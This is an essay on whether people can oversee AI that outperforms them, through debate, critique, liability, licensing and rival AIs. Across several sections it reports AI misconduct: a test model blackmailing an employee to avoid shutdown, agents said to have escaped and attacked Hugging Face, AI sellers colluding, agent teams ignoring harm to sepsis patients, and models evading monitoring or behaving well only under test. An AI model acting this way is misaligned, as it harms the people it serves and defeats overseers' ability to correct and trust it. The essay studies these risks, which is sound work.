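Researchers have proposed several ways for people to judge systems that outperform them. The simplest is *assisted critique*, in which one AI points out possible flaws in another's work and a reviewer confirms them, which is usually easier than finding them. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer code, and reviewers preferred its critiques of naturally occurring bugs to those of paid human reviewers 63 per cent of the time. The model also reported problems that did not exist, though people working with it did this less than the model did alone. By December 2025 OpenAI was using an automatic reviewer on its own code, and engineers changed their code in response to about half of its comments. A reviewer learns much less when the critic finds nothing, because the work may be sound or the critic may have missed a flaw.

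In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AIs defend opposite answers before a weaker judge. Suppose they disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps. The judge asks each for its figure at the halfway point. If the figures match, the disagreement arose in the second half; otherwise, it arose in the first. After 20 such questions, a single step remains, and the judge can check it herself.

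Dividing an argument into steps often does not reveal the mistake. If an argument has 100 independent steps and each is 99 per cent likely to be right, the whole argument has only a 37 per cent chance of being right, yet an honest debater may be unable to say which step is wrong. In 2025 Irving and two colleagues designed a version of debate in which one AI divides up the problem and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. They proved that the honest side can win without locating the mistake, provided that small errors in those estimates do not change the answer.

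In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about stories they had not read. They were right 88 per cent of the time after watching two AIs debate, and 60 per cent of the time without help. But the debaters' main advantage over the people was that they could read the story and quote from it. In a Google DeepMind study the same year, judges had the same information as the debaters, and debate had mixed results compared with letting the judges answer alone.

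In 2025, Joshua Engels and three colleagues had language models of different strengths play oversight games against one another. They estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a model rated 400 points higher on the scale used for chess, a gap at which the stronger player would score about ten times as much as the weaker. The overseer would succeed 52 per cent of the time in a debate game, but only 10 per cent when it had to find a flaw planted in code. The rates fell further as the gap widened.

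A third proposal is to train a strong model on a weaker judge's labels and hope that it learns what the judge was aiming at rather than copying the mistakes. Researchers score this by the share of the gap it closes:

share closed = (result − judge's accuracy) / (best possible result − judge's accuracy).

Suppose a judge is right 60 per cent of the time, and a stronger model would be right 90 per cent of the time if trained on perfect labels. If the stronger model reaches 84 per cent when trained on the judge's labels, it has closed 80 per cent of the gap. In 2023 OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model and came close to that figure on language tasks, but did far worse at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer. In April 2026 Anthropic had copies of Claude search for better methods. The copies closed nearly all of the gap between two small models, while human researchers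 had closed about a quarter. When Anthropic tried the best method on one of its own larger models, it found no significant improvement.

Researchers could calculate these shares only because they already had the correct labels. If an AI were more capable than everyone, nobody would have such labels, and people would have to trust that a method that had worked across smaller gaps in capability still worked.

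### Patients cannot judge surgeons either

Other surgeons can judge a surgeon's work, and medical boards, courts and insurers all rely on them. This answers a sceptic who might say that surgeons do not rule their patients, even though patients cannot judge them. A patient's own medical knowledge also makes a difference, as it did for the Californian mothers who were doctors. Lange adds that human experts share methods and standards, so others can partly reconstruct an expert's reasoning even when he does not explain it.

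An AI more capable than every human would have no human colleagues of equal skill to check its work. People could partly make up for this by spending more time and using more reviewers. The investigators who studied the 737 MAX came to understand software that the regulator had missed, and teams of specialists could take an AI's work apart piece by piece in the same way. An AI can also repeat a task a hundred times for inspection, which no surgeon can do. These methods would help as long as people could understand each piece with enough effort. Beyond that, people would need other AIs to check the work, and Catalini and colleagues warn that these may have the same blind spots.

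There may also be fewer people qualified to judge. People become experts largely by doing routine work as beginners, and Catalini and colleagues expect AI to take over much of that work. Chandra and colleagues think some of their 50 problems would until recently have made good first research projects for physics students but are now suitable only as practice.

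## Would norms, liability and licensing still restrain such an AI?

Professional norms, lawsuits and licensing boards restrain a doctor partly because she has a conscience, savings and a career. An AI servant may have none of these. Kolt (2026) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that fines and prison deter only someone who values money or freedom. Developers could build an AI that cared about its own money, but that would give it a reason to put its interests ahead of its user's, which is the problem agency law exists to solve. An AI that valued its freedom might resist people who tried to switch it off. People would therefore have to find substitutes for a conscience, savings and a career, or apply the safeguards to the humans behind the AI.

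### Training in place of a conscience

The closest counterpart to a doctor's professional norms is the training that developers use to shape an AI's character. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) compared several kinds of training on older versions of Claude and tested the results with fictional dilemmas. In one, the model reads a company's e-mails and learns that the employee who is about to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him.

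Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with more such examples to about 1 per cent. Examples in which a person faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice worked equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text. The model apparently learned how to behave from advising other people, and it also did better on a broader audit of its conduct. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

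Jack Lindsey, who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, is less encouraging about such training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the account of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that training directly on the test dilemmas improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. They do not fully understand why their better methods worked, and their models misbehaved more often when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Even after training, a model gave different accounts of what Claude believes and what it believes itself, so it may have learned to describe Claude's beliefs without adopting them.

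An optimist could still say that developers have advantages that no medical school has. They can choose the principles an AI learns, put it in the same tempting situation thousands of times, change one detail and try again. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents describing different principles, then gave both the same final training. The models ended up with different values. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for ways to train ten known faults, such as deception and flattery, out of a model. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

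The optimist's case depends on tests that would reveal a failure. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 3,000 independent tests. By a standard statistical rule, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as one in 1,000. If it met a million such situations a day, it could misbehave in 1,000 of them. This estimate also assumes that real situations resemble the tests. Chen and colleagues chose faults that public benchmarks already measure, and they distinguish these from problems where people would have to rely on their own flawed judgement to decide whether a fix had worked.

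A wider capability gap would make the tests less reliable, because a more capable AI might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasted. Developers can now catch some misconduct by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but Lindsey reports that one of Anthropic's newest models is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Researchers may therefore have to inspect the model's internal activity. Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence about how their methods scale, and call the alignment of superintelligent AI an unsolved problem. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), their colleague Evan Hubinger, who posts as evhub, says he thinks most current models are pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

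Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that no amount of such training can work. Human feedback reduces honesty, politeness and safety to a single score, so Sarma thinks a model trained on that score can only trade these values against one another. To follow a norm, it would have to rule out some acts whatever their benefits. Sarma describes the training fairly, but a model trained to maximise a score does not necessarily calculate one whenever it acts. Doctors also trade patients' welfare against income, as their response to Medicare's fees suggests, and few people conclude that doctors have no norms.

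Even if the training worked perfectly, on Pettit's strict view an AI's good character would not be a check on its power, any more than a surgeon's conscience is. The developer could check that power by retraining the AI, but patients would then depend on the developer. The developer could change the norms of every copy of its AI with one update, and no single body has such rapid control over the conscience of every doctor.

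### Suing someone who can pay

A patient cannot usefully sue an AI that owns nothing, so the law has to hold the people who make or use it liable. Courts have begun to do this. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a man whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

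Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain how existing law could hold a hospital liable for harm caused by its AI servant. Under agency law, an employer is liable for harm that employees cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A court could treat the AI like an employee if the hospital had enough control over it. The hospital could also be liable for its own carelessness in choosing or supervising the AI.

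Carelessness becomes harder to prove as the capability gap widens. If no doctor could have spotted the AI's mistake, the hospital can plausibly argue it took all the care anyone could. Liability that depends on control has a similar weakness, because people may have little control over an AI they do not understand.

Product liability avoids part of this problem. A company that sells a defective product can be liable however careful it was, and Gabison and Xian note that this *strict liability* can apply to every firm in the supply chain. The injured person must still prove a defect, which in American courts often means describing a safer design the maker could have used. Few patients could do that for an AI. A European Union directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026 makes proof easier. It counts software as a product and requires courts to consider a product's ability to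 keep learning after it is sold. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect once the claimant shows that one is likely.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) write in *Law at the Speed of AI* that it is still an open question whether the firm that uses an AI agent should also face strict liability. They warn that firms might stop using agents if they could not insure against the risk. They have also designed a legal registry for AI agents and want governments to adopt it, so they have an interest in showing that existing law falls short.

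### Harm that exceeds the firm's assets

Strict liability makes a firm pay for harm only as long as it has money. Suppose that an AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected loss is $1 billion. If the developer is worth $20 billion, the most it can lose is $20 billion, so its own expected loss is only $0.2 billion. In general,

firm's expected loss = probability × the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets.

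| Harm, with a 1% chance | Expected loss to everyone | Expected loss to a firm worth $20 billion | Share the firm bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion | 100% |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $0.2 billion | 20% |
| $1,000 billion | $10 billion | $0.2 billion | 2% |

If the firm could remove the $100 billion risk by spending $0.5 billion on safety, the spending would save society as a whole twice what it cost, but the firm itself would lose $0.3 billion. This problem rarely arises with surgeons, because one operation can injure only one patient and the surgeon's insurance usually covers the damages. A more capable AI that more people relied on could do more harm, so the firm would bear a smaller share of it.

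Governments could require developers to carry insurance for the full amount, and the premium would then reflect the whole risk. Insurers do not yet sell nearly that much cover. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) reports that new policies expressly covering AI have eight-figure limits per organisation (under $100 million), which is less than 0.1 per cent of the harm in the example. Some general liability policies began to exclude generative AI in January 2026.

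Larger insurance policies might not make anyone more careful. Bauer models professionals who promise to pay if they fail to catch an AI's mistakes. More cover from an insurer that never inspects them does not widen the range of jobs for which this promise can distinguish skilled professionals from unskilled ones, but cover from an insurer that audits their training and staffing does. An insurer of AI developers would likewise have to judge how safe each AI was. If nobody could understand the AI, the insurer's auditors would be no better able to judge its safety than anyone else.

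The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed another remedy in 2024, which is to charge firms for catastrophic risks when smaller accidents reveal them. Suppose that the carelessness behind the 1 per cent chance of disaster also has a 10 per cent chance of causing a minor accident. The firm bears $0.2 billion of the $1 billion expected loss, so $0.8 billion is missing. A court could recover it by adding punitive damages of

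$0.8 billion / 0.1 = $8 billion

after a minor accident, which the firm could afford. American courts would probably not allow this at present. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the actual harm, so an accident that did $10 million of damage would support less than $100 million. The method also assumes that minor accidents come first and that people notice them.

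### California against OpenAI

California is testing how far existing law can reach a developer. In November 2026 it sued OpenAI over an attack on Hugging Face by the company's AI agents that July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It does not rely on what the agents intended. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when the victim reported it.

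California is suing OpenAI under two old and flexible laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances. It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it operates and give up profits from the allegedly risky practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that California had singled it out over a problem that every major AI company has found, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the incident.

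The unfair practices law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. If each of 500 agents counted as one violation, OpenAI could owe up to $1.25 million. If a million customers had each relied on a misleading promise about safety, it could owe up to $2.5 billion. The order to change its practices may matter more than a penalty of either size. Like Weil's proposal, the suit uses an incident that injured nobody to act against a larger danger.

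OpenAI is unlikely to escape liability just because nobody could have predicted exactly what its agents would do. Blycha and colleagues explain that courts in several countries ask only whether the kind of harm was foreseeable. California cites OpenAI's own research, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. That finding helps the state show that OpenAI knew of the danger, but it is also a reason to doubt how much winning the case would achieve. A judge can order a company to monitor its agents more closely, but this will not help much if the agents can evade the monitoring, because the company could then comply only by not running them.

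### An examination for an AI doctor

Regulators can also intervene before an AI harms anyone, by deciding whether it may practise. In January 2026 Utah began a one-year trial in which a company called Doctronic lets an AI renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a doctor's approval. The list excludes painkillers and drugs for attention deficit disorder. Illinois, by contrast, banned AI therapy in August 2025. Therapists there may use AI for administrative work, but they may not let it treat clients or make therapeutic decisions, and each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. In Congress, Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill in January 2025 that would let an AI prescribe drugs if federal regulators approved it and the state authorised it.

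AI already diagnoses difficult cases better than many doctors. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study, published in *Science* in October, in which the company's system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests.

| Simulated cases | AI correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from a leading medical journal | 83% | 36% |
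| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians could consult reference materials on the hard cases. The simulations did not require anyone to examine a patient or explain a frightening result, so they measure only part of a doctor's work.

The study also shows one way to examine an AI that is better than its examiners. The journal's cases already had a known diagnosis, often from a biopsy or an operation, so the examiners could check the AI's answer against it without being better diagnosticians than the AI. This method works less well for treatment, because a patient's record shows what happened after the treatment she had, but not what would have happened after the one the AI recommended.

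Passing an ordinary medical examination would prove little about an AI's fitness to practise. By 2023, language models could answer enough questions from the American licensing examination to pass, but no state gave them a licence. For a person, the examination is only the last step after years of treating patients under supervision. It tests a few hundred facts on the assumption that someone who knows them also knows much that isn't tested. That assumption may fail for a model that learned in a very different way. Developers can also train a model on similar questions, which could raise its score without improving anything else, as happened with Claude's dilemmas. The examination would then be less useful.

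Supervised practice might be a better test. Under Utah's original terms, doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI works alone. If they find no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 250, or 1.2 per cent, by the rule applied to the 3,000 tests. A larger trial could give a more precise figure, but only for errors the doctors could recognise.

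The examiners' interests matter too. Doctors who set the standard would be judging a competitor, as North Carolina's dentists did when they ordered teeth whiteners out of business. The Illinois social workers' association supported the state's ban on AI therapy. It may well have been right about the danger to patients, but its members also stood to gain from the ban. AI companies know their products best, but they have the opposite interest. A regulator with lay leaders and its own testers could avoid both conflicts of interest, but it would need staff whom AI companies also want to hire.

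A licence for an AI would in some ways resemble the approval of an aircraft design more than a doctor's licence. All copies of a model share its faults, so a regulator that found a serious fault would have to suspend every copy, as regulators did with the 737 MAX. The threat of suspension would deter the developer, which would lose its revenue, whether or not the AI cared about practising medicine. A suspension would also harm patients if millions of them had no other doctor.

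### What a signature is worth

Many lawmakers prefer to keep a licensed human responsible for what an AI recommends. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of some high-risk systems. A California law passed in 2024 allows only a licensed professional to deny an insurance claim on the grounds that the care is not medically necessary. The professional has a licence and savings to lose, so norms, liability and licensing can still restrain her.

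But her approval protects the patient only if she makes the decision herself. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna used a computer system to reject more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If those figures are right, the software had de facto authority over the rejections, though formal authority remained with the doctors.

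More time would not help a reviewer who knows much less than the AI. Suppose a physician is right in about 36 per cent of hard cases and the AI in about 83 per cent, as in Microsoft's study, and their mistakes are unrelated. When only one of them is right, the AI is right about 90 per cent of the time. A physician who overruled the AI whenever they disagreed would therefore usually harm the patient. If she always deferred to it, her review would add nothing. To improve on the AI's decisions, she would need to know when it is likely to be wrong.

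Reviewers may also lose the skill they started with. Bauer describes a study of doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After they had worked with AI for a while, the share of unassisted examinations in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Other researchers dispute that AI caused the fall. In his own model, people learn only when they work through a case that the AI gets wrong, and their skill fades in the cases they merely approve. To keep it constant, they must work through a share of all cases equal to

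*γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*),

where *γ* is the rate at which skill fades, *φ* is how much each of the AI's failures teaches, and *π* is how often the AI fails. With the values he uses for radiology, including a failure rate of 10 per cent, the share is 92 per cent. If the AI failed only 1 per cent of the time, it would be over 99 per cent, and the AI would save the radiologists almost no work.

These figures are illustrative, as Bauer did not estimate them from radiologists' work. People can also learn from more than an AI's failures in live use. Radiologists could practise on old scans, much as pilots use simulators, and hospitals could test reviewers by adding known mistakes to the AI's reports. Airports similarly test baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of harmless bags. Such tests would show whether a reviewer was paying attention, but they could include only mistakes that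 people already know how to recognise.

Without matching the AI's skill, a human signatory could still make sure that the patient understood the choice and that the treatment served what the patient wanted, and she could refuse to proceed if it did not. If the law also made her answer for technical errors that she could not have detected, she would be in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", where a person takes the blame for a machine she barely controls. The patient would have someone to sue, but the threat of a lawsuit would not make the AI's next recommendation safer unless the developer faced it too.

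## Could people switch to a rival AI, or use one AI to check another?

Rulers who could not judge an expert's work used to have other experts judge it. Weber, as translated in *Theoretical Genealogies*, describes a ruler who has become a dilettante and chairs a permanent council. The responsible expert submits a formal paper, the other members give reasoned votes, and the ruler approves or rejects the decision. He thus "keeps one expert in check by others" without mastering every subject. Rulers dropped such councils when they came to value quick, unambiguous decisions more than thorough ones.

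People could treat AI servants the same way, by asking one developer's AI to review another's advice and by leaving an AI that serves them badly. This requires several developers whose mistakes and interests differ. Otherwise, the second AI will approve whatever the first got wrong. People also need a way to use a disagreement between two advisers who both know more than they do.

### The market in 2026

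Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, received 88 per cent of what firms spent on language models in 2025, according to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026). Anthropic's share had risen from 12 to 40 per cent in two years while OpenAI's fell from 50 to 27 per cent, so a leading position is not secure. Yet only 11 per cent of firms' teams changed provider in a year, while 66 per cent upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. Firms usually add a provider rather than replace one. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) likewise found that many apps use several models at once. A firm that already pays two providers can shift work between them fairly easily.

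People can also download *open-weight* models and run them on their own computers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best of these about four months behind the best closed models on average in 2026, and six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the cyber gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). No developer can withdraw or alter a copy that a firm has already downloaded. Like the council's substitute engineer, the copy limits what the firm can lose if its main supplier proves untrustworthy. It would give less protection if AI began to improve several times faster, because a model four months behind would then be a much poorer substitute.

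Switching is harder for some customers than for others. One person can open an account with a rival in minutes, though the new AI will lack the information the old one gathered about her over the years. A firm has to retest software it built around a particular model. A government may also have to approve the new supplier to handle secret information. Users seem reluctant to give up quality, too. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many developers' models, found that demand responded little to price and that many users paid more for capability or reliability. An AI far ahead of its rivals could therefore keep its users even if it offered them poor terms.

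### Three advisers who fail together

Suppose that three AI advisers each give wrong advice 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, all three are wrong together in

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 per cent

of cases. Now suppose that half of each adviser's errors come from a common cause, such as a false claim in a textbook that all three learned from. The common cause misleads all of them 5 per cent of the time, so they fail together in slightly over 5 per cent of cases, about fifty times as often.

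| Number of advisers | All wrong, if errors are unrelated | All wrong, if half of each one's errors share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.0% |

A second adviser still nearly halves the risk of following bad advice without any warning, but further advisers add almost nothing.

Real models seem closer to the last column than to the one before it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average.

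Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. Every model failed on the same 17 problems (5.2 per cent), about twice as many as the similarity between pairs of models would predict. The figure is imprecise because there were so few problems, and some of the 17 failures could be mistakes in the answer key, as several of Astra's supposed physics errors were.

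Kohli calculated how many independent opinions a panel of AI judges is worth. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the panel is worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent votes. In Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. Panels of ten people were worth roughly four to six. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. "Wrong" here means that they disagreed with most of 100 people, and some of the sentences were ambiguous.

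The resemblance appears even stronger in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. The 0.77 exaggerates the resemblance, because every forecaster's error is measured against the same outcomes. Two people who always answered "50 per cent" would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no sources of information.

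### Why rivals resemble one another

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) treats a different brand name as weak evidence that two models are independent, because developers train on much of the same public text and test on the same benchmarks. They also sometimes start from the same base model or train one model on another's answers. The paper cites research in which combining models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. Spiro adds that developers use similar designs and similar human feedback.

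Choosing a checker from another developer therefore helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how often two models both accept a false claim. For two models that are each wrong with probability *p*, the rate is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

When the models' judgements were read from their internal activity, pairing different model families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another way of reading the activity, that share rose slightly.

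More capable models also make more similar mistakes, as both Kim and colleagues and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found. They can still fail together less often if they make fewer mistakes overall. With *p* at 10 per cent and *ρ* at 0.4, two models share an error in 4.6 per cent of cases. If *p* fell to 1 per cent while *ρ* doubled to 0.8, that figure would fall to 0.8 per cent. But the remaining shared errors would be the ones a second AI was least likely to catch, and people would probably have stopped looking for them.

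### Using a disagreement

When Weber's experts disagreed, the ruler at least learned that the question was open. People can use a disagreement between AIs the same way, by delaying a decision or paying for a closer look. Choosing the right side is harder. In the test of Colombian law, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Chen also found that software trained to pick the best model for each question captured almost none of the possible gain. If a person can check the answer, as with a mathematical proof, she can settle the dispute herself. Otherwise she may follow the more persuasive adviser.

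A client without expertise can catch some of an AI's errors by looking for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately about pairs of opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and that it is smaller. A model that accepts both must be wrong, which anyone can see without knowing arithmetic. This check exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers. It cannot expose a model that is consistently wrong, so it would become less useful as developers trained models to be more consistent.

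### Sellers who never spoke

AIs with different knowledge could still fail as checks on one another if they had a reason to cooperate. Economists have studied such cooperation among AI agents that set prices. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), four AI sellers set prices for 200 rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit and no way to communicate. Each would earn about 0.08 a round at the competitive price and 0.20 at the monopoly price. A seller who undercut the other three could earn 0.34 for one round, but would then earn 0.08 a round if the others retaliated. Sellers who care enough about later rounds therefore have a reason to keep prices high.

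Four copies of Claude earned 79 per cent of the extra profit a monopoly would make, four of Gemini 72 per cent and four of DeepSeek 24 per cent. Four of OpenAI's GPT earned none of it, because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level. Mixing models did not reliably help buyers. Only the market with one seller from each developer was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Lee used each developer's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so stronger models might behave differently.

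Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found collusion easier to disrupt. Two patient AI sellers priced 22 per cent above the competitive level. The markup fell to 10 per cent when one of them cared only about the short run, to 7 per cent when one had less data, and to 3 per cent when there were five patient sellers. But it was still 21 per cent when a larger model was paired with a smaller one, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to use a weaker AI to restrain a stronger one.

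These agents served their owners, who wanted profit, at the expense of buyers. An AI that covered up another AI's faults would instead be betraying the person who asked it to check, and the pricing experiments do not show that AIs would do this. They do show that forbidding an AI to communicate with its checker might not prevent the two from cooperating. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) adds that AIs might read each other's code, while people have no such way to inspect one another. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can safely cooperate with a copy the first time they meet.

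### Teams in which nobody checks

Checking can also fail without any common interest. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. They could not do both, so they had to choose between safety and savings. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager divided it among eight programmers running on the same model.

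With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's programs, by 59 percentage points. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often. When they noticed that it would harm patients, they were more likely to ignore this, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and have the manager write a safety specification.

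The gap varied a great deal. For the same model, it was only 3 points on a second task, recommending news articles. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and teams of models from different developers might do better or worse.

Human experts also fail to check one another, as Thiokol's and NASA's staff did when they came to accept damaged O-rings as normal. Sometimes they protect one another deliberately. Tennessee's medical board returned a licence to a doctor who had sold prescriptions, and Weber thought that officials shared an interest in preserving the bureaucracy that employed them. An AI reviewer has no career to protect, and its developer may profit from exposing a rival's faults. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, so AI reviewers may favour similar models even without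 a motive to protect them.

### What a good record can prove

People who cannot check an AI's work might rely on its record instead. Under the reputation formula, an expert stays honest as long as the gain from cheating is below some threshold. Suppose one adviser in ten would cheat for any gain above 90 and the rest never would. If no job has yet offered a gain of more than 50, every adviser has a perfect record. A client who has watched a million such jobs should still think her adviser has a one-in-ten chance of being someone who would cheat for a gain of 100.

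This matters less for surgeons, because their next operation usually resembles the last. An AI could answer e-mails faultlessly for years and then be given control of a country's electricity grid. Its record would be good evidence that it was competent at e-mail and honest when it had little to gain, but weak evidence that it wasn't waiting for a chance to gain more.

Common faults show up quickly in a model that serves millions of people, and one exposed betrayal would damage the reputation of every copy, so the developer has much to lose. But a thousand copies do not provide a thousand separate tests of character, because they share the same flaws. If each of 1,000 surgeons has a 1 per cent chance of some hidden flaw, about ten will have it, and patients who find out can turn to the others. If one model has the same chance, usually none of its 1,000 copies will have the flaw, but one time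 in a hundred all of them will, and they may reveal it at the same moment.

New versions weaken the evidence further, since they may behave differently from the old model even if they keep its name. Fradkin found that use of a new model typically rises fast and levels off within weeks, long before anyone could know how it behaves over years. Even an established model's record may not carry over to new working conditions. Srinivasan and colleagues found that how an agent behaved on its own did not predict how a team of its copies would behave.

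### An AI on each person's side

An optimist could answer that switching would still be much easier with AI than with human experts. The heart patient has one surgeon within a day's drive, and training another takes over a decade. But an AI developer with enough computers can take on a million new customers without training anyone. The patient could also ask five AIs her question in a minute, without showing any of them the others' answers. Chen found that when models are equally good, a varied group does better than a uniform one, and Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that differences among AIs can break up collusion.

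She could also have her own AI, whose only job was to look after her interests. Hadfield and Koh expect such agents to make it easier to search for and compare products, which would increase competition. Her agent could notice and add a treatment that an AI doctor had left off its list, even if it were no better a doctor. A rival proposer would have helped the voters in the school budget model in the same way.

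This is the best case for exit, especially where the patient can judge the options herself once she sees them. The case is weaker where she needs her agent to judge them, because the agent would probably run on one of the same few leading models and could share the AI doctor's mistakes even if it were loyal to her. An open-weight model on her own computer would depend less on the companies behind those models, but it would be less capable. Her agent might also misunderstand what she wants. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which AI agents search for partners on people's behalf. In that model, when enough different qualities matter, people do better by meeting two candidates themselves than by letting an agent with a slightly wrong picture of who they are search an unlimited number.

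Switching also makes people less dependent on a particular AI, but not on AI in general. Americans in the 1950s could usually change doctors, but they could not escape the terms that organised doctors had set. If people could no longer manage without AI, being able to switch would protect them only as long as the AIs, or the companies behind them, did not act together.

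## What would such an AI still need from people?

Even when American doctors acted together, they needed a great deal from everyone else. A surgeon is an expert in one field and a layperson in all the others, so her mechanic and her bank can mislead her much as she could mislead a patient. Her income depends on patients or on someone who pays for their care, and if they refuse to pay, she needs courts and police that other people run. When she grows old, someone else takes over her post. Surgeons also disagree about treatment, compete for jobs and vote for different parties. Surgeons who advise a town about its hospital live with the consequences of that advice if they later fall ill there.

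Lists of safeguards rarely mention these conditions, perhaps because they hold for every human expert. An AI able to do every job would escape most of them. It would not be a layperson in any field, and it would need an income only if it had to buy things from people. Developers replace models much sooner than hospitals replace surgeons, but a new model may have the same aims as the one it replaces. Models from rival developers might disagree with each other, but thousands of copies of one model would rarely do so. The AI would not have to drink the water it had declared safe, so it would not share the health risk if it was wrong. It would still need courts and police, or something like them, to protect the computers it ran on, as long as people could seize them.

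### Chips, electricity and permission

In Emerson's theory, whatever an AI needs from people gives them power over it. At present it needs them for almost everything.

| What AI needs | Who supplies it now | Who could supply it if AI did most work |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Engineers and factory workers | AI, with capable enough robots |
| Electricity | Power companies and their crews | AI, with the same robots |
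| Maintenance | Technicians in data centres | AI, though perhaps later than other jobs |
| Legal permission | Legislatures, regulators and courts | Still people |
| Decisions to train and deploy it | Executives and their staff | People on paper, but they might simply approve what AI recommends |

Only people could give an AI legal permission, however capable it became. But refusing permission would protect them only if they could enforce the refusal. If AI ran the power grid and guarded the data centres, people might be no more able to enforce a ban on using it than Frederick the Great was to enforce his decrees on serfdom.

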